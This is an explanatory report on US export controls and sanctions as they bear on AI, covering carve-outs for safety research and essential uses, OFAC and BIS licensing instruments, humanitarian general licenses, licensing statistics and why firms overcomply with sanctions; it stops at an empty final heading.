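# Exceptions for safety research and essential uses under AI export controls

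## Export controls, sanctions and what a carve-out does

Export controls and economic sanctions are laws that restrict dealings with foreigners for reasons of security or foreign policy. Export controls restrict what may leave the country, such as missile parts or advanced computer chips, and who may receive it. Sanctions restrict dealings with particular people, companies, governments or whole countries, whatever the goods. American laws matter most for artificial intelligence because American companies design the leading AI chips and build most of the leading models.

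Export controls and sanctions forbid broad categories of dealings, then permit some of them. A trade embargo may still allow medicine, and a ban on sending technology abroad may exempt published science. A carve-out is a rule that permits a dealing these laws would otherwise forbid. Carve-outs take several legal forms, and the form determines who has to act before a dealing can go ahead, how long that takes, and who is liable if someone misreads the rule.

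### Persons and items

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs US sanctions. A few of its programs ban nearly all trade with a place. In October 2026 OFAC listed these places as Cuba, Iran, North Korea and three regions of Ukraine: Crimea and the so-called Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics. Most programs instead target individuals and organizations, which OFAC names on its List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons. Americans may not deal with anyone on the list, wherever that person lives. An American who comes to hold a listed person's property must freeze it and report it within ten business days. The same rule applies to the property of any company in which listed persons together own 50 percent or more, even if the company itself is not listed.

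These duties fall on US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, everyone inside the United States, and US companies and their foreign branches. Foreigners have fewer duties, but they may not, for example, cause an American to break the rules.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods and of dual-use goods, which have both commercial and military applications, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR use the word "item" for goods, software and technology. Under *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the rules, the EAR apply to nearly every item in the United States, to American items wherever they are, and to some foreign-made items that contain enough controlled American content or are produced directly from American technology. For most foreign-made goods, "enough" means more than 25 percent of the value,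 or more than 10 percent if the goods are going to one of the few countries under the tightest restrictions.

The scope of the EAR is very wide, but for most items this has no practical effect. An office chair in Ohio is subject to the EAR, yet its owner can ship it almost anywhere without a license. An export needs a license only if another part of the rules requires one because of what the item is, where it is going, who will use it or for what purpose. Published information and the results of fundamental research are not subject to the EAR.

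A single transaction can fall under both export controls and sanctions. Suppose an American company sells a server full of advanced AI chips to a firm in Malaysia, and a person on OFAC's list owns half of that firm. The seller needs permission from BIS because of the chips and separate permission from OFAC because of the owner. BIS's definitions limit its license exceptions to exports that the Commerce Department itself licenses, unless BIS indicates otherwise.

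Sanctions and export controls overlap when medicine is exported to Iran. OFAC runs the licensing procedure, but the procedure is open only to medicines that are not on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of items it singles out for control. Some vaccines are on that list. An exporter therefore has to determine how a medicine is classified under export controls before it can use the humanitarian route in sanctions law.

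### What counts as an export

If a company in California sells a server of AI chips to a university in São Paulo, sending it to Brazil is an export. BIS defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, so emailing a design file abroad also counts. If the university later sells the server to a laboratory in Chile, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. The American rules still apply, even though no American takes part. If the university instead hands the server to a company across town, that is an in-country transfer, a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country.

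The end user is the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. In this example, that is the university, not the freight company or the agent who took delivery. The end use is what the end user does with the item, such as modelling the climate. Switching the server from climate modelling to weapons design would also be an in-country transfer, even if the server stayed at the university.

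A seller cannot escape rules about end users and end uses by not asking questions. Many of these rules apply when the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which BIS defines to include awareness that the use is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if the seller willfully avoided the facts.

A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The EAR treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even though nothing crosses a border. Under the EAR, an engineer in California who shows controlled source code to an Indian colleague on a work visa has exported it to India. If the colleague held a green card, there would be no export, because permanent residents are not foreign persons under the EAR. The definition covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object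 code, which machines execute. A release occurs only when an inspection or exchange actually reveals the technology or source code to the foreign person.

### What AI controls can reach

A government that wants to limit who uses advanced AI can control four things: chips, remote computing power, model weights, and the use of a model over the internet. American law treats them very unevenly.

Export controls are most settled for chips, because chips are physical objects that someone has to ship. BIS requires a license to send advanced AI chips to many countries, including China. On November 19, 2026, it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS added them because of diversion, which is when a permitted export is passed to a forbidden user or use.

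A customer rents remote computing power when it runs its work on chips in somebody else's data center. In 2009, and again in 2014, BIS took the view that supplying computing capacity this way is not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips that nobody could lawfully ship to it without a license. The rule of November 2026 narrows this gap, and BIS (2026) said it aimed to bring remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipment. BIS attached the license requirement to the hardware, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and did not declare the rental itself an export. A seller now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that will supply more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of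 computing power, to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with a model's architecture, make up the working model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, alter it and study its internals. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, extended export controls to weights, but the government never enforced it. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and formally did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the same November rule that deals with data centers.

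Use over the internet is the most disputed of the four. The user types a request and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. For years companies relied on BIS advisory opinions under which remote use of software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In June 2026 the Commerce Department departed from that position when it ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to two of them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Fable is one of the two models) objects that such access may not meet the definition of a deemed export, because a user who never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code has arguably received no release of technology.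 The government would probably reply that a rival can train its own system on a model's answers to a huge number of questions, so access gives away much of what the weights would.

These controls can shut out people they were not meant to stop. A foreign safety researcher without chips or weights could not examine a model's inner workings or repeat another laboratory's experiment on it. A government tester such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, often before their release, would have to judge a model from its developer's own account. A hospital that uses a foreign model to read scans or keep records could lose it overnight.

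Safety researchers and essential services often need exactly what the target of a control needs. A researcher who studies how a model could help an attacker needs the same model as the attacker, and a chip in a hospital's data center can run other work just as well. A carve-out therefore needs some feature that lets an exporter or an official tell these users from the target. In the November rule, BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what to show shoppers and social-media users, because it considered them less of a threat. That carve-out depends on the end use. For the five newly added countries, BIS also exempted chips going to companies with a US headquarters or a US parent, provided that it receives certain reports. This second carve-out depends on who the end user is, which is much easier to check from outside than what a data center is computing on a given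 day.

### The instruments

Four legal instruments do most of this work. Sanctions law supplies the exemption and the general license, export-control law supplies the license exception, and both systems have specific licenses. (BIS calls its own specific licenses simply "licenses", and by its definitions a license exception is not a license.)

| Instrument | Who must act | How fast the permission works | Who bears the risk of error |
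|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption: the statute or resolution places the dealing outside the prohibition | No one has to apply; the user checks that the dealing fits | At once | The user |
| General license: a published permission for anyone who meets its terms | No one has to apply; the user checks and follows the terms | At once, until the agency withdraws it | The user |
| Specific license: a permission for a named applicant and a described dealing | The applicant asks and the agency decides | After a review of no fixed length | Mostly the agency, if the applicant described the dealing truthfully and keeps to the terms |
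| License exception: a standing permission in the EAR | The exporter checks the conditions; a few exceptions require a filing with BIS first | Usually at once | The exporter |

Some sanctions programs exempt personal communications, humanitarian donations, travel and informational materials. General licenses commonly cover humanitarian work and the official business of the US government. OFAC calls these licenses "self-executing" because a person who meets the terms can go ahead without writing to anyone.

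In exchange for that speed, users must judge for themselves whether a general license covers them. If a charity decides that a payment falls within a license and OFAC later disagrees, the charity may have broken the law, and penalties can be substantial. OFAC advises "great care" even in relying on its earlier opinion letters, and it can change an unpublished interpretation without first giving public notice. Many firms respond with overcompliance, refusing or ending lawful dealings because they fear breaking the law or because checking costs too much.

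A specific license removes most of that doubt, since an official has reviewed the transaction and approved it. But the applicant has to wait, and OFAC does not commit to a fixed time. It reviews applications case by case, generally in the order they arrive. The license also expires, and OFAC (2026) recommends applying for renewal at least 60 days beforehand.

Applying for a license may rarely lead to one. From January to March 2026, OFAC received 322 applications to export food, medicine and medical devices to Iran, according to its *Report of Licensing Activities*. It made 298 determinations and issued three licenses. It formally denied no one. Two applications were returned without action, and one applicant received guidance about a general license. OFAC gives no breakdown of the other 292 determinations, which can include interpretive letters and closed files, so they should not all be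 counted as refusals.

The evidence on export controls is thinner and comes from an interested party. The US-China Business Council, a trade group, surveyed its members in August 2026 about licenses for China. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026) reports that many members described long delays, and that 82 percent of those affected said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order.

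General licenses spare people the wait for individual approval, but an agency can withdraw them as quickly as it grants them. On August 24, 2026, OFAC indefinitely suspended five general licenses for Iran, including those for academic exchanges and conference-related services (*Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses*, 2026). People had fifteen days, until September 8, to wind down activities that relied on them. A statutory exemption is safer in this respect because OFAC cannot suspend it by issuing a rule.

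## How sanctions law permits some dealings

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which allows the President to restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. This power is broad, but Congress exempted four kinds of dealing from it. Any other dealing that sanctions forbid requires a general or specific license from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC).

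### Exemptions

Subsection (b) of the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section, 50 U.S.C. 1702, bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit:

- personal communications, such as letters and telephone calls, that transfer nothing of value
- donations of articles such as food, clothing and medicine to relieve human suffering
- the import or export of information and informational materials, whether commercial or not
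- transactions that ordinarily go with travel, such as paying for meals and lodging abroad

The exemption for donations is the weakest. The President can override it by determining that gifts would seriously impair his ability to deal with the emergency, that they are a response to coercion, or that they would endanger American forces in combat. President George W. Bush made the first of these determinations in September 2001, in Executive Order 13224, the basis of today's counterterrorism sanctions. The exemption also covers only gifts of goods, so a charity that ships donated antibiotics can rely on it, but one that pays a clinic's nurses probably cannot.

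The President has no such override for information. The information exemption, known as the Berman Amendment after Representative Howard Berman, dates from 1988. The first version listed objects: publications, films, posters, phonograph records, photographs, microfilms, microfiche and tapes. In 1994 Congress added compact disks, CD ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds. As *Legislative History Berman Amendment* documents, it also extended the exemption to "information" itself, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Congress added the travel exemption in 1994 too, but left in place the travel restrictions then in force against countries under an IEEPA embargo.

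OFAC reads the Berman Amendment more narrowly than its wording might suggest. It has limited what publishers may do under the amendment, and its regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, exclude software subject to the EAR, as well as equipment and network capacity for transmitting data. Most unpublished American software is subject to the EAR even when it needs no export license, so a company cannot send an ordinary commercial program to a sanctioned customer by calling it information.

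The exemptions limit only the President's powers under IEEPA. BIS issues its export controls under a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the Berman Amendment would not stop BIS from controlling model weights. Even within sanctions law, OFAC's main counterterrorism regulations omit the usual exemptions for travel, information and personal communication, according to a note on *31 CFR 594.207*. Executive Order 13224 also draws on the United Nations Participation Act, which contains no such exemptions.

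### A general license, clause by clause

During the Somali famine of 2011, aid groups urgently asked OFAC for a general license, and it reportedly responded slowly. In January 2014, Congress gave OFAC 45 days to recommend ways to answer such requests faster, according to the Charity & Security Network. On December 21, 2022, OFAC gave nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) a standing permission in 29 sets of sanctions regulations (OFAC, 2022).

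The wording barely changes from one set of regulations to the next. In the narcotics trafficking regulations, section 536.514(a) authorizes transactions that are "ordinarily incident and necessary" to certain activities "by a nongovernmental organization", as long as the organization is not a listed trafficker. The section does not define an NGO or require one to register. Because it authorizes transactions rather than organizations, it also covers the bank that sends a charity's money and the company that trucks its supplies. Several Afghanistan licenses also use the phrase "ordinarily incident and necessary", and OFAC's guidance, *Afghanistan-Related Sanctions*, gives fuel, rent, telephone service and security guards as examples of what may qualify.

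Paragraph (b) lists the activities. They must be non-commercial, and the NGO must design them to benefit the civilian population directly. They must also fall into one of six categories:

1. humanitarian projects, including health services
2. democracy building, including the rule of law and access to information
3. education, including international exchanges
4. non-commercial development projects
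5. protection of the environment and natural resources
6. disarmament and peacebuilding

Scientific research is not its own category of permitted activity. An NGO that studied AI safety with a listed institute would have to present the project as education or an exchange, and would bear the risk if OFAC disagreed.

Paragraph (c) excludes a transfer of funds from the permission if the person who starts or processes the transfer knows, or has reason to know, that the money is meant for a listed trafficker. A bank therefore has to consider who will receive the money as well as who is sending it. The paragraph still allows payments for taxes, fees, import duties, permits, licenses and public utilities. Without that allowance, an aid group could not clear a shipment through a port if a listed person controlled the port's customs office.

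Under paragraph (d), OFAC may issue specific licenses for work that the general license does not cover, such as clearing landmines. According to a note, users must still comply with every other law. An NGO that wants to bring a controlled computer into the country may therefore need a license from BIS. The section has no expiry date and does not require users to report what they do. Part 501 of OFAC's regulations, which applies across its programs, requires them to keep records.

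The same rule added a license for food, medicine and medical devices, but only for listed individuals and only in quantities fit for personal use. It would let a pharmacist fill a listed person's prescription but would not cover bulk supplies for a hospital that person owned. OFAC took its definitions of medicine and medical device from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so exporters can rely on existing law when they classify a product.

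A companion rule covered the official business of the US government and of international organizations such as the United Nations and the Red Cross. The law firm Wiley Rein noted in *OFAC Streamlines Humanitarian General Licenses Across Sanctions Programs* that the list of organizations can differ between programs. Some versions also exclude certain transfers of funds. A user therefore has to read the version in each applicable program.

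Together, these licenses amended more than 30 sanctions programs, according to a 2023 OFAC fact sheet, but they leave gaps. The embargoes have their own licenses, which *General note on GLs authorizing transactions of and related to NGOs* listed in June 2024 for North Korea, Iran, Syria and the occupied regions of Ukraine. Cuba's rules cover humanitarian projects whether or not an NGO runs them. Another gap concerns groups that the State Department has designated as foreign terrorist organizations. Hall notes in *New OFAC Licenses Facilitate Humanitarian Transfers* that the State Department has no authority to license aid work with these groups, whereas the Treasury can license dealings under its own sanctions.

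### The Afghanistan licenses

In August 2021 the Taliban, whom OFAC lists as global terrorists, took over the government of Afghanistan. The United States had no embargo on the country, but an importer paying customs duty or a charity paying for electricity might now be dealing with a listed group.

OFAC issued seven general licenses in five months. On September 24, 2021, it issued License 14 for humanitarian work and License 15 for trade in food, medicine and medical devices. License 16, for personal remittances, followed on December 10. On December 22, OFAC added Licenses 17, 18 and 19 for the US government, international organizations and NGOs. Each of these six licenses permits only the dealings it describes. Other dealings involving the Taliban or the Haqqani Network, an allied group also on OFAC's list, remain forbidden.

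OFAC's *General License No. 20*, issued on February 25, 2022, works the other way round. It authorizes all transactions involving Afghanistan or its governing institutions that the counterterrorism sanctions would otherwise prohibit, and then makes four exclusions:

1. payments to the Taliban, the Haqqani Network, companies they own by half or more, or listed officials who lead governing institutions, except for taxes, fees, permits, utilities and the like
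2. luxury goods and services for any of them
3. debits from a listed person's account at an American bank
4. dealings with any other person listed under the counterterrorism sanctions, unless OFAC has authorized them separately

The earlier six licenses did not cover a textile importer, because its trade is commercial and does not involve food or medicine. The importer can use License 20 as long as it avoids the exclusions. OFAC's *Provision of Humanitarian Assistance to Afghanistan and Support for the Afghan People* (2022) confirms that people may rely on License 20 instead of the narrower licenses where they overlap.

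The first exclusion could have blocked much of what the license allows, because listed Taliban leaders run government ministries. But OFAC has said in its published answers that it does not treat a payment to an Afghan governing institution or state-owned company as a payment to the Taliban or to the listed official in charge. It also assured foreigners that the United States would not sanction them for doing what the licenses would allow an American to do.

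License 20 permits more than the December 2022 licenses partly because it applies to dealings with a government. A ban on dealing with Afghanistan's government would have affected the whole population. Narcotics traffickers do not usually run public services such as electricity, so OFAC can permit narrow categories of aid and leave the rest of the ban on dealing with them intact.

### How long general licenses last

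License 20 has no expiry date. OFAC's *Selected General Licenses Issued* still included all seven Afghanistan licenses in April 2026, and OFAC's guidance still described them in September. Hakimi reported in *Washington Warns US Companies Over Dealing With Taliban-Ruled Afghanistan* that the State Department has urged American companies to use extreme caution when doing business in Afghanistan. The warning does not change the license, but a cautious company may give it as much weight as the license.

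Other permissions have been less stable. In August 2026, OFAC suspended Iran General License G, which had allowed academic exchanges since March 2014. The same notice suspended licenses covering remittances, sports exchanges and some teaching by Americans in third countries. It directed people who had used the suspended licenses to apply for specific licenses. The five suspended licenses did not include Iran General License E, which is for NGOs. The suspension also did not affect the Berman Amendment, so an American who can no longer rely on the conference license may still send an Iranian colleague a published paper.

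Some licenses are temporary from the start. One lets companies negotiate the sale of the foreign business of Lukoil, a Russian oil company. OFAC's list showed version 131D of this license, dated March 30, 2026. By September 18 it had reached version 131J, according to OFAC's *Expiration of Emergency With Respect to the Situation in Ethiopia* (2026). Anyone relying on such a license has to keep checking for the current version.

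A carve-out also becomes unnecessary when the underlying sanctions end. The Ethiopia emergency expired in September 2026, and OFAC delisted the people sanctioned under it and removed the related guidance from its website. The Zimbabwe sanctions program, whose regulations received the NGO license in December 2022, ended in 2024. OFAC does not always keep its guidance up to date. In September 2026, an answer on its Afghanistan page, last updated in February 2022, still listed Syria among the places under comprehensive sanctions.

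### Specific licenses

To get a specific license, someone with an interest in the transaction applies to OFAC, usually through its website. A licensing officer reviews the application and may ask the State Department for foreign policy advice. The applicant can follow the case online through ten statuses, such as "Pending Interagency Review" and "Pending with Applicant". For Afghanistan, OFAC may license a transaction if it serves US foreign policy interests, so showing that it is harmless may not be enough.

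OFAC can grant or deny the license, but it often sends a "return-without-action" letter instead. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OFAC's Licensing Program Would Benefit From System Enhancements* (2018) explains that this letter can mean either that the applicant didn't supply enough information in time or that the applicant never needed a license. OFAC's statistics count the two cases together, although only in the second is the applicant free to go ahead.

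The auditors also looked at cases that OFAC had "Closed without Determination", about a tenth of the closed cases from July 2013 to July 2016. Senior officials told them that OFAC seldom used this code, and only when an applicant did not respond. Only three of the 17 such cases in the auditors' sample fit that description. In some of the others, OFAC could not have issued the license in time, or staff had told the applicant orally that no license was necessary.

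An applicant who is denied a license can ask OFAC to reconsider because of new facts or changed circumstances, or can apply again, under the rule reproduced by CustomsMobile. Applications and licenses can generally be released to the public under the Freedom of Information Act, although the government can withhold some business information. A laboratory applying to share unpublished work would therefore have to consider what it disclosed in its application.

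Applications to OFAC across all its programs rose from about 7,000 in fiscal 2013 to 12,000 in fiscal 2016, according to the Inspector General. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 6 to 26 percent of OFAC's authorized positions were vacant in fiscal years 2014 to 2019, even though OFAC's budget grew by 58 percent.

OFAC has published waiting times for only one kind of application, those to export food, medicine and medical devices, mostly to Iran. The averages below are in business days and come from its quarterly reports for 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2023.

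| Quarter | Licenses issued | Average wait for a license | Average wait for any decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2019 | 7 | 75 | 101 |
| January to March 2021 | 15 | 85 | 61 |
| July to September 2022 | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| April to June 2023 | 2 | 27 | 18 |

Each average is based on a handful of cases, so a single slow application could change it substantially. Still, the gap between 85 business days (about four months) and 13 (less than three weeks) is large. In the 2019 quarter, return-without-action letters took 131 business days on average, so some exporters may have waited half a year to learn that their application was incomplete or that they had not needed one.

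The reports for three later quarters give outcomes but no waiting times. OFAC received 20 applications and issued 15 licenses from July to September 2024, and received 29 and issued 10 in the same quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it received 322 applications and issued only three licenses. Much of this apparent collapse in approvals reflects an increase in applications for agricultural products, from six in the 2025 quarter to 297, which OFAC did not explain. But licenses for medicine and medical devices also fell, from seven in the 2025 quarter to one in early 2026, while applications for them rose from 23 to 25.

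OFAC gives priority to humanitarian requests. Lawyers at Steptoe wrote on LexBlog that, in their experience, OFAC can answer well-prepared requests from aid groups remarkably quickly.

### UN and EU practice

UN sanctions bind every member state, but each state has to put them into its own law. Before 2022 the Security Council made exceptions for aid separately in each sanctions program. It wrote standing exceptions, which need no prior approval, into its sanctions on Somalia, Afghanistan and Haiti. It added the exceptions for Somalia and Afghanistan only years after imposing the sanctions, according to *Treasury Department Implements Security Council Resolution Establishing a Humanitarian Carveout*.

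The UN Security Council created one exception for all UN asset freezes in Resolution 2664, adopted on December 9, 2022. Aid organizations may provide the money, goods and services that humanitarian work and basic human needs require, even when a listed person might benefit. The exception does not lift other UN measures, such as arms embargoes and bans on particular goods. The Council at first limited the exception to two years for sanctions on Al-Qaida and the Islamic State, where governments worried most about diversion, but removed that limit in December 2024 in Resolution 2761.

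OFAC issued its December 2022 licenses to carry out Resolution 2664. Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Releases New Licenses, Regulation Updates to Ease Delivery of Humanitarian Aid* (2022) reported that the Treasury called the United States the first country to do so. The Security Council had exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freeze, while OFAC kept its own prohibition and permitted the aid through a general license, which it can amend or withdraw.

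EU law distinguishes between exemptions, which work as they do in American law, and derogations. Under a derogation, a dealing is prohibited unless a national authority authorizes it beforehand. This is much like a specific license, except that the governments of up to 27 member states may interpret the same text.

Since 2023 the EU has used both exemptions and derogations in several of its own sanctions programs. UN agencies, the Red Cross and other listed kinds of organization are exempt, and other groups can request a derogation. Some of these regulations treat a request as granted if the authority does not refuse it, ask for information or claim more time within five working days. Under OFAC's procedure, an applicant who gets no reply has to keep waiting.

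### Choosing between the instruments

The three American instruments divide the work and the risk differently.

| | Exemption | General license | Specific license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate | Immediate once it exists | Weeks or months |
| Certainty | Hard to repeal, but users must interpret it themselves | Detailed terms and guidance, but the agency can withdraw it | High for the dealing described, until the license expires |
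| Reach | Anyone, for the few subjects Congress chose | Anyone who meets the terms | The named applicant and the described dealing |
| Risk of abuse | No advance check, and often no report | No advance check, though terms can exclude risky payments or require reports | False applications, or diversion after approval |
| Work for officials | Enforcement | Drafting, guidance and enforcement | Reviewing every case and consulting other agencies |
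| Work for users | Interpreting the law | Checking each term and keeping records | Applying, waiting and keeping to the terms |

A general license saves officials from reviewing each case, but they still have to explain its terms. OFAC's 2022 fact sheet listed 25 published questions and answers about its seven Afghanistan licenses. That work is worthwhile when thousands of people want to make similar transactions, such as sending money to relatives. For a rare and risky transaction, issuing a specific license may take less effort than drafting a rule that people could safely use without individual review.

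Users who judge for themselves whether a license covers them risk a large fine if they are wrong. Under IEEPA, the maximum civil penalty is $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the government need not show that the violation was willful. The U.S. Code protects people who rely in good faith on OFAC's regulations, but it does not specify whether that protection covers someone who honestly misread a license.

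Officials can combine general and specific licenses, as OFAC did when it supplemented its general license for NGOs with specific licenses for work such as landmine clearance. The general license then covers users whom a bank can easily recognize, and officials spend their time on the harder cases. However, none of these permissions requires banks to make payments or manufacturers to sell, and many have declined to do so for medicine and aid.

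## Why firms refuse business the law allows

A bank that turns down a lawful payment loses a small fee, but if it misreads the law and accepts an unlawful one, it can lose millions of dollars. That difference explains many refusals, even by firms that know the rules and would like to help the customer.

Pierre-Hugues Verdier's *Sanctions Overcompliance* (2023) describes three forms of overcompliance. A firm may refuse all business with a sanctioned party when the law forbids only some of it. It may refuse a party that no government has sanctioned, such as a Russian bank with one sanctioned shareholder. Or it may follow sanctions that do not bind it, as when a European bank drops a customer that only the United States has sanctioned.

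### The firm's decision

A firm that cares only about money will agree to a dealing if

margin > checking cost + (chance of a violation × cost of a violation)

The cost of a violation includes the penalty, legal fees, the internal investigation and any business the firm loses afterwards. Verdier similarly describes a firm weighing the benefit of the dealing against the penalty it expects, discounted by how likely it thinks successful enforcement is.

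Suppose a company could earn $2,000 by selling laboratory equipment to a foreign hospital, but would spend $1,500 checking the buyer. It estimates a 0.2 percent chance that the sale will lead to a $2 million loss. A safe harbor would cut that chance to 0.01 percent. Safe harbors are legal promises that the government will not penalize anyone who follows stated steps, even if the transaction turns out to break the rules. These figures are invented.

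| | Without a safe harbor | With a safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Checking cost | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Expected cost of a violation | 0.2% × $2 million = $4,000 | 0.01% × $2 million = $200 |
| Expected result | Loss of $3,500 | Gain of $300 |

After paying for the check, the company has $500 left to cover the risk. It will therefore sell only if the chance of the $2 million loss is below 0.025 percent, or 1 in 4,000. Halving the original risk would not be enough. A safe harbor would not help either if following its steps cost more than $2,000, because that expense alone would use up the margin.

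Companies are more likely to go ahead with larger sales. If the margin were $20,000 and the risk and checking cost stayed the same, the company could expect to gain $14,500. Verdier observes that firms may pay for legal advice on valuable deals, but they judge many others by rough proxies such as the customer's nationality. Small firms may leave a market because they do too little business there to justify the cost of compliance.

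The formula simplifies the real decision. Nobody can tell the company whether its risk is 0.2 percent or 0.01 percent, though the difference determines whether it sells. Executives and staff also worry about their own liability, so the employee who decides may weigh the risks differently from the company. That employee could be prosecuted for approving a forbidden sale, but would probably only annoy a customer by refusing a lawful one.

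### When several firms must agree

A sale abroad usually requires the agreement of several firms besides the seller. Suppose a manufacturer, a freight company, an insurer, the seller's bank and the buyer's bank must all agree, and each does so 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five agree is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. For that chance to reach 80 percent, each firm would have to agree about 96 percent of the time.

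In practice the decisions are not independent. If all five firms use the same lists and similar software, they will tend to refuse the same deals, so more than 33 percent of deals should get through. A seller refused by one bank can also try another, though an insurer that hears of the refusal may take it as a warning and refuse too.

### Liability without fault

Acting honestly does not protect a firm, since civil penalties do not require willfulness.

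In April 2026 BIS announced a settlement with a Californian manufacturer over 18 violations. The company had sold about $400,000 worth of brushes through distributors to two Chinese companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that cannot receive many exports without a license. The penalty was $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the sales, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026). The manufacturer knew who the buyers were but did not know that such ordinary goods needed a license, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.7 Million Penalty for Export Violations*. BIS suspended the penalty for a year and will waive it if the company trains its staff, audits its controls and meets other conditions.

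Another exporter did know the rule and had screening software to comply with it, but a data entry error kept a restricted Chinese company out of the screening, and 74 shipments went through. BIS penalized the exporter anyway (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity*).

The problem is harder for carriers because they rarely know what is in a package. The Commerce Department fined FedEx for aiding and abetting export violations by delivering packages that contained controlled items. FedEx objected that it carries millions of packages a day without knowing their contents. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the department's view that a company can be liable for aiding and abetting without knowing of the violation. Verdier comments that leaving a market may sometimes be a carrier's only practical way to control this risk, which leaves thousands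 of lawful packages undelivered.

### Penalties

Sanctions law and export law set similar maximum penalties. The figures below come from CustomsMobile's copy of the sanctions rules and from BIS's *Penalties*. They date from January 2025 and still apply because the government canceled the 2026 inflation adjustment. A shutdown had left it without the price data it needed, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

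| | Sanctions under IEEPA | Export controls under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty for each violation | $377,700 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater | $374,474 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Maximum criminal penalty | $1 million and 20 years in prison | $1 million and 20 years in prison |

Under this formula, the maximum penalty is largest relative to the sale when the deal is small. For a sanctions violation, the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of a $1 million sale but almost 38 times the value of a $10,000 sale. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR. For a company that depends on exports, that could cost more than any fine.

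Most penalties fall well short of the maximum. When a firm reports its own violation and the case is not egregious, OFAC starts its calculation at half the value of the transaction, up to a cap, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export and Sanctions Penalties Increased*. That would be $5,000 on a $10,000 sale, so a firm that reports one small mistake is unlikely to owe a $2 million fine. It would lose that much only through legal costs, lost customers or many violations at once. But the firm cannot count on leniency. BIS tells companies in its penalty guidance that they have no right to a settlement offer, whatever it has agreed to in other cases.

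Policy is moving toward larger fines. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that current fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He listed recent penalties of $95 million for Cadence Design Systems and $252 million for Applied Materials, both over exports to companies on the Entity List (Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026)). A pending bill would raise the maximum fine to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value, according to its sponsor's announcement, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). A committee approved the bill 44 to 0 in April 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives records, 2026).

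The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) that government training and outreach for exporters had slowed while penalties rose. A violation now costs firms more, and they have less guidance on avoiding one.

### BNP Paribas

The French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in July 2014 to conspiring to violate US sanctions. A judge ordered it to forfeit $8.83 billion and pay a fine of $140 million, at the time the largest financial penalty in any criminal case. The bank also received five years of probation. Under a related settlement with New York's financial regulator, it parted with 13 employees, including its chief operating officer, and for a year could not clear dollar payments through New York for the business lines most involved. (U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced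 for Conspiring to Violate the International Emergency Economic Powers* sets out these terms.)

BNP Paribas admitted that from 2004 to 2012 it knowingly moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for sanctioned Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. Its compliance staff had raised concerns about the Sudanese business. Some of the Iranian transactions continued for almost two years after the bank began an internal investigation and promised to cooperate.

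So the case is weak evidence of how the government would treat a bank that misread a humanitarian license. It does show how much a bank, even a foreign one, can lose. Any bank that sends dollars through New York depends on American banks to process the payments. US authorities have penalized many foreign banks for sending forbidden payments, on the theory that this caused an American bank to break the law.

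Settlements can also require firms to be more cautious than the law does. In 2012 the British bank HSBC agreed with the Justice Department to screen customers against OFAC's lists in every country and every currency, even where US sanctions did not otherwise apply. So when one of HSBC's foreign branches refuses a customer, the bank may have little choice.

### Vague and changing rules

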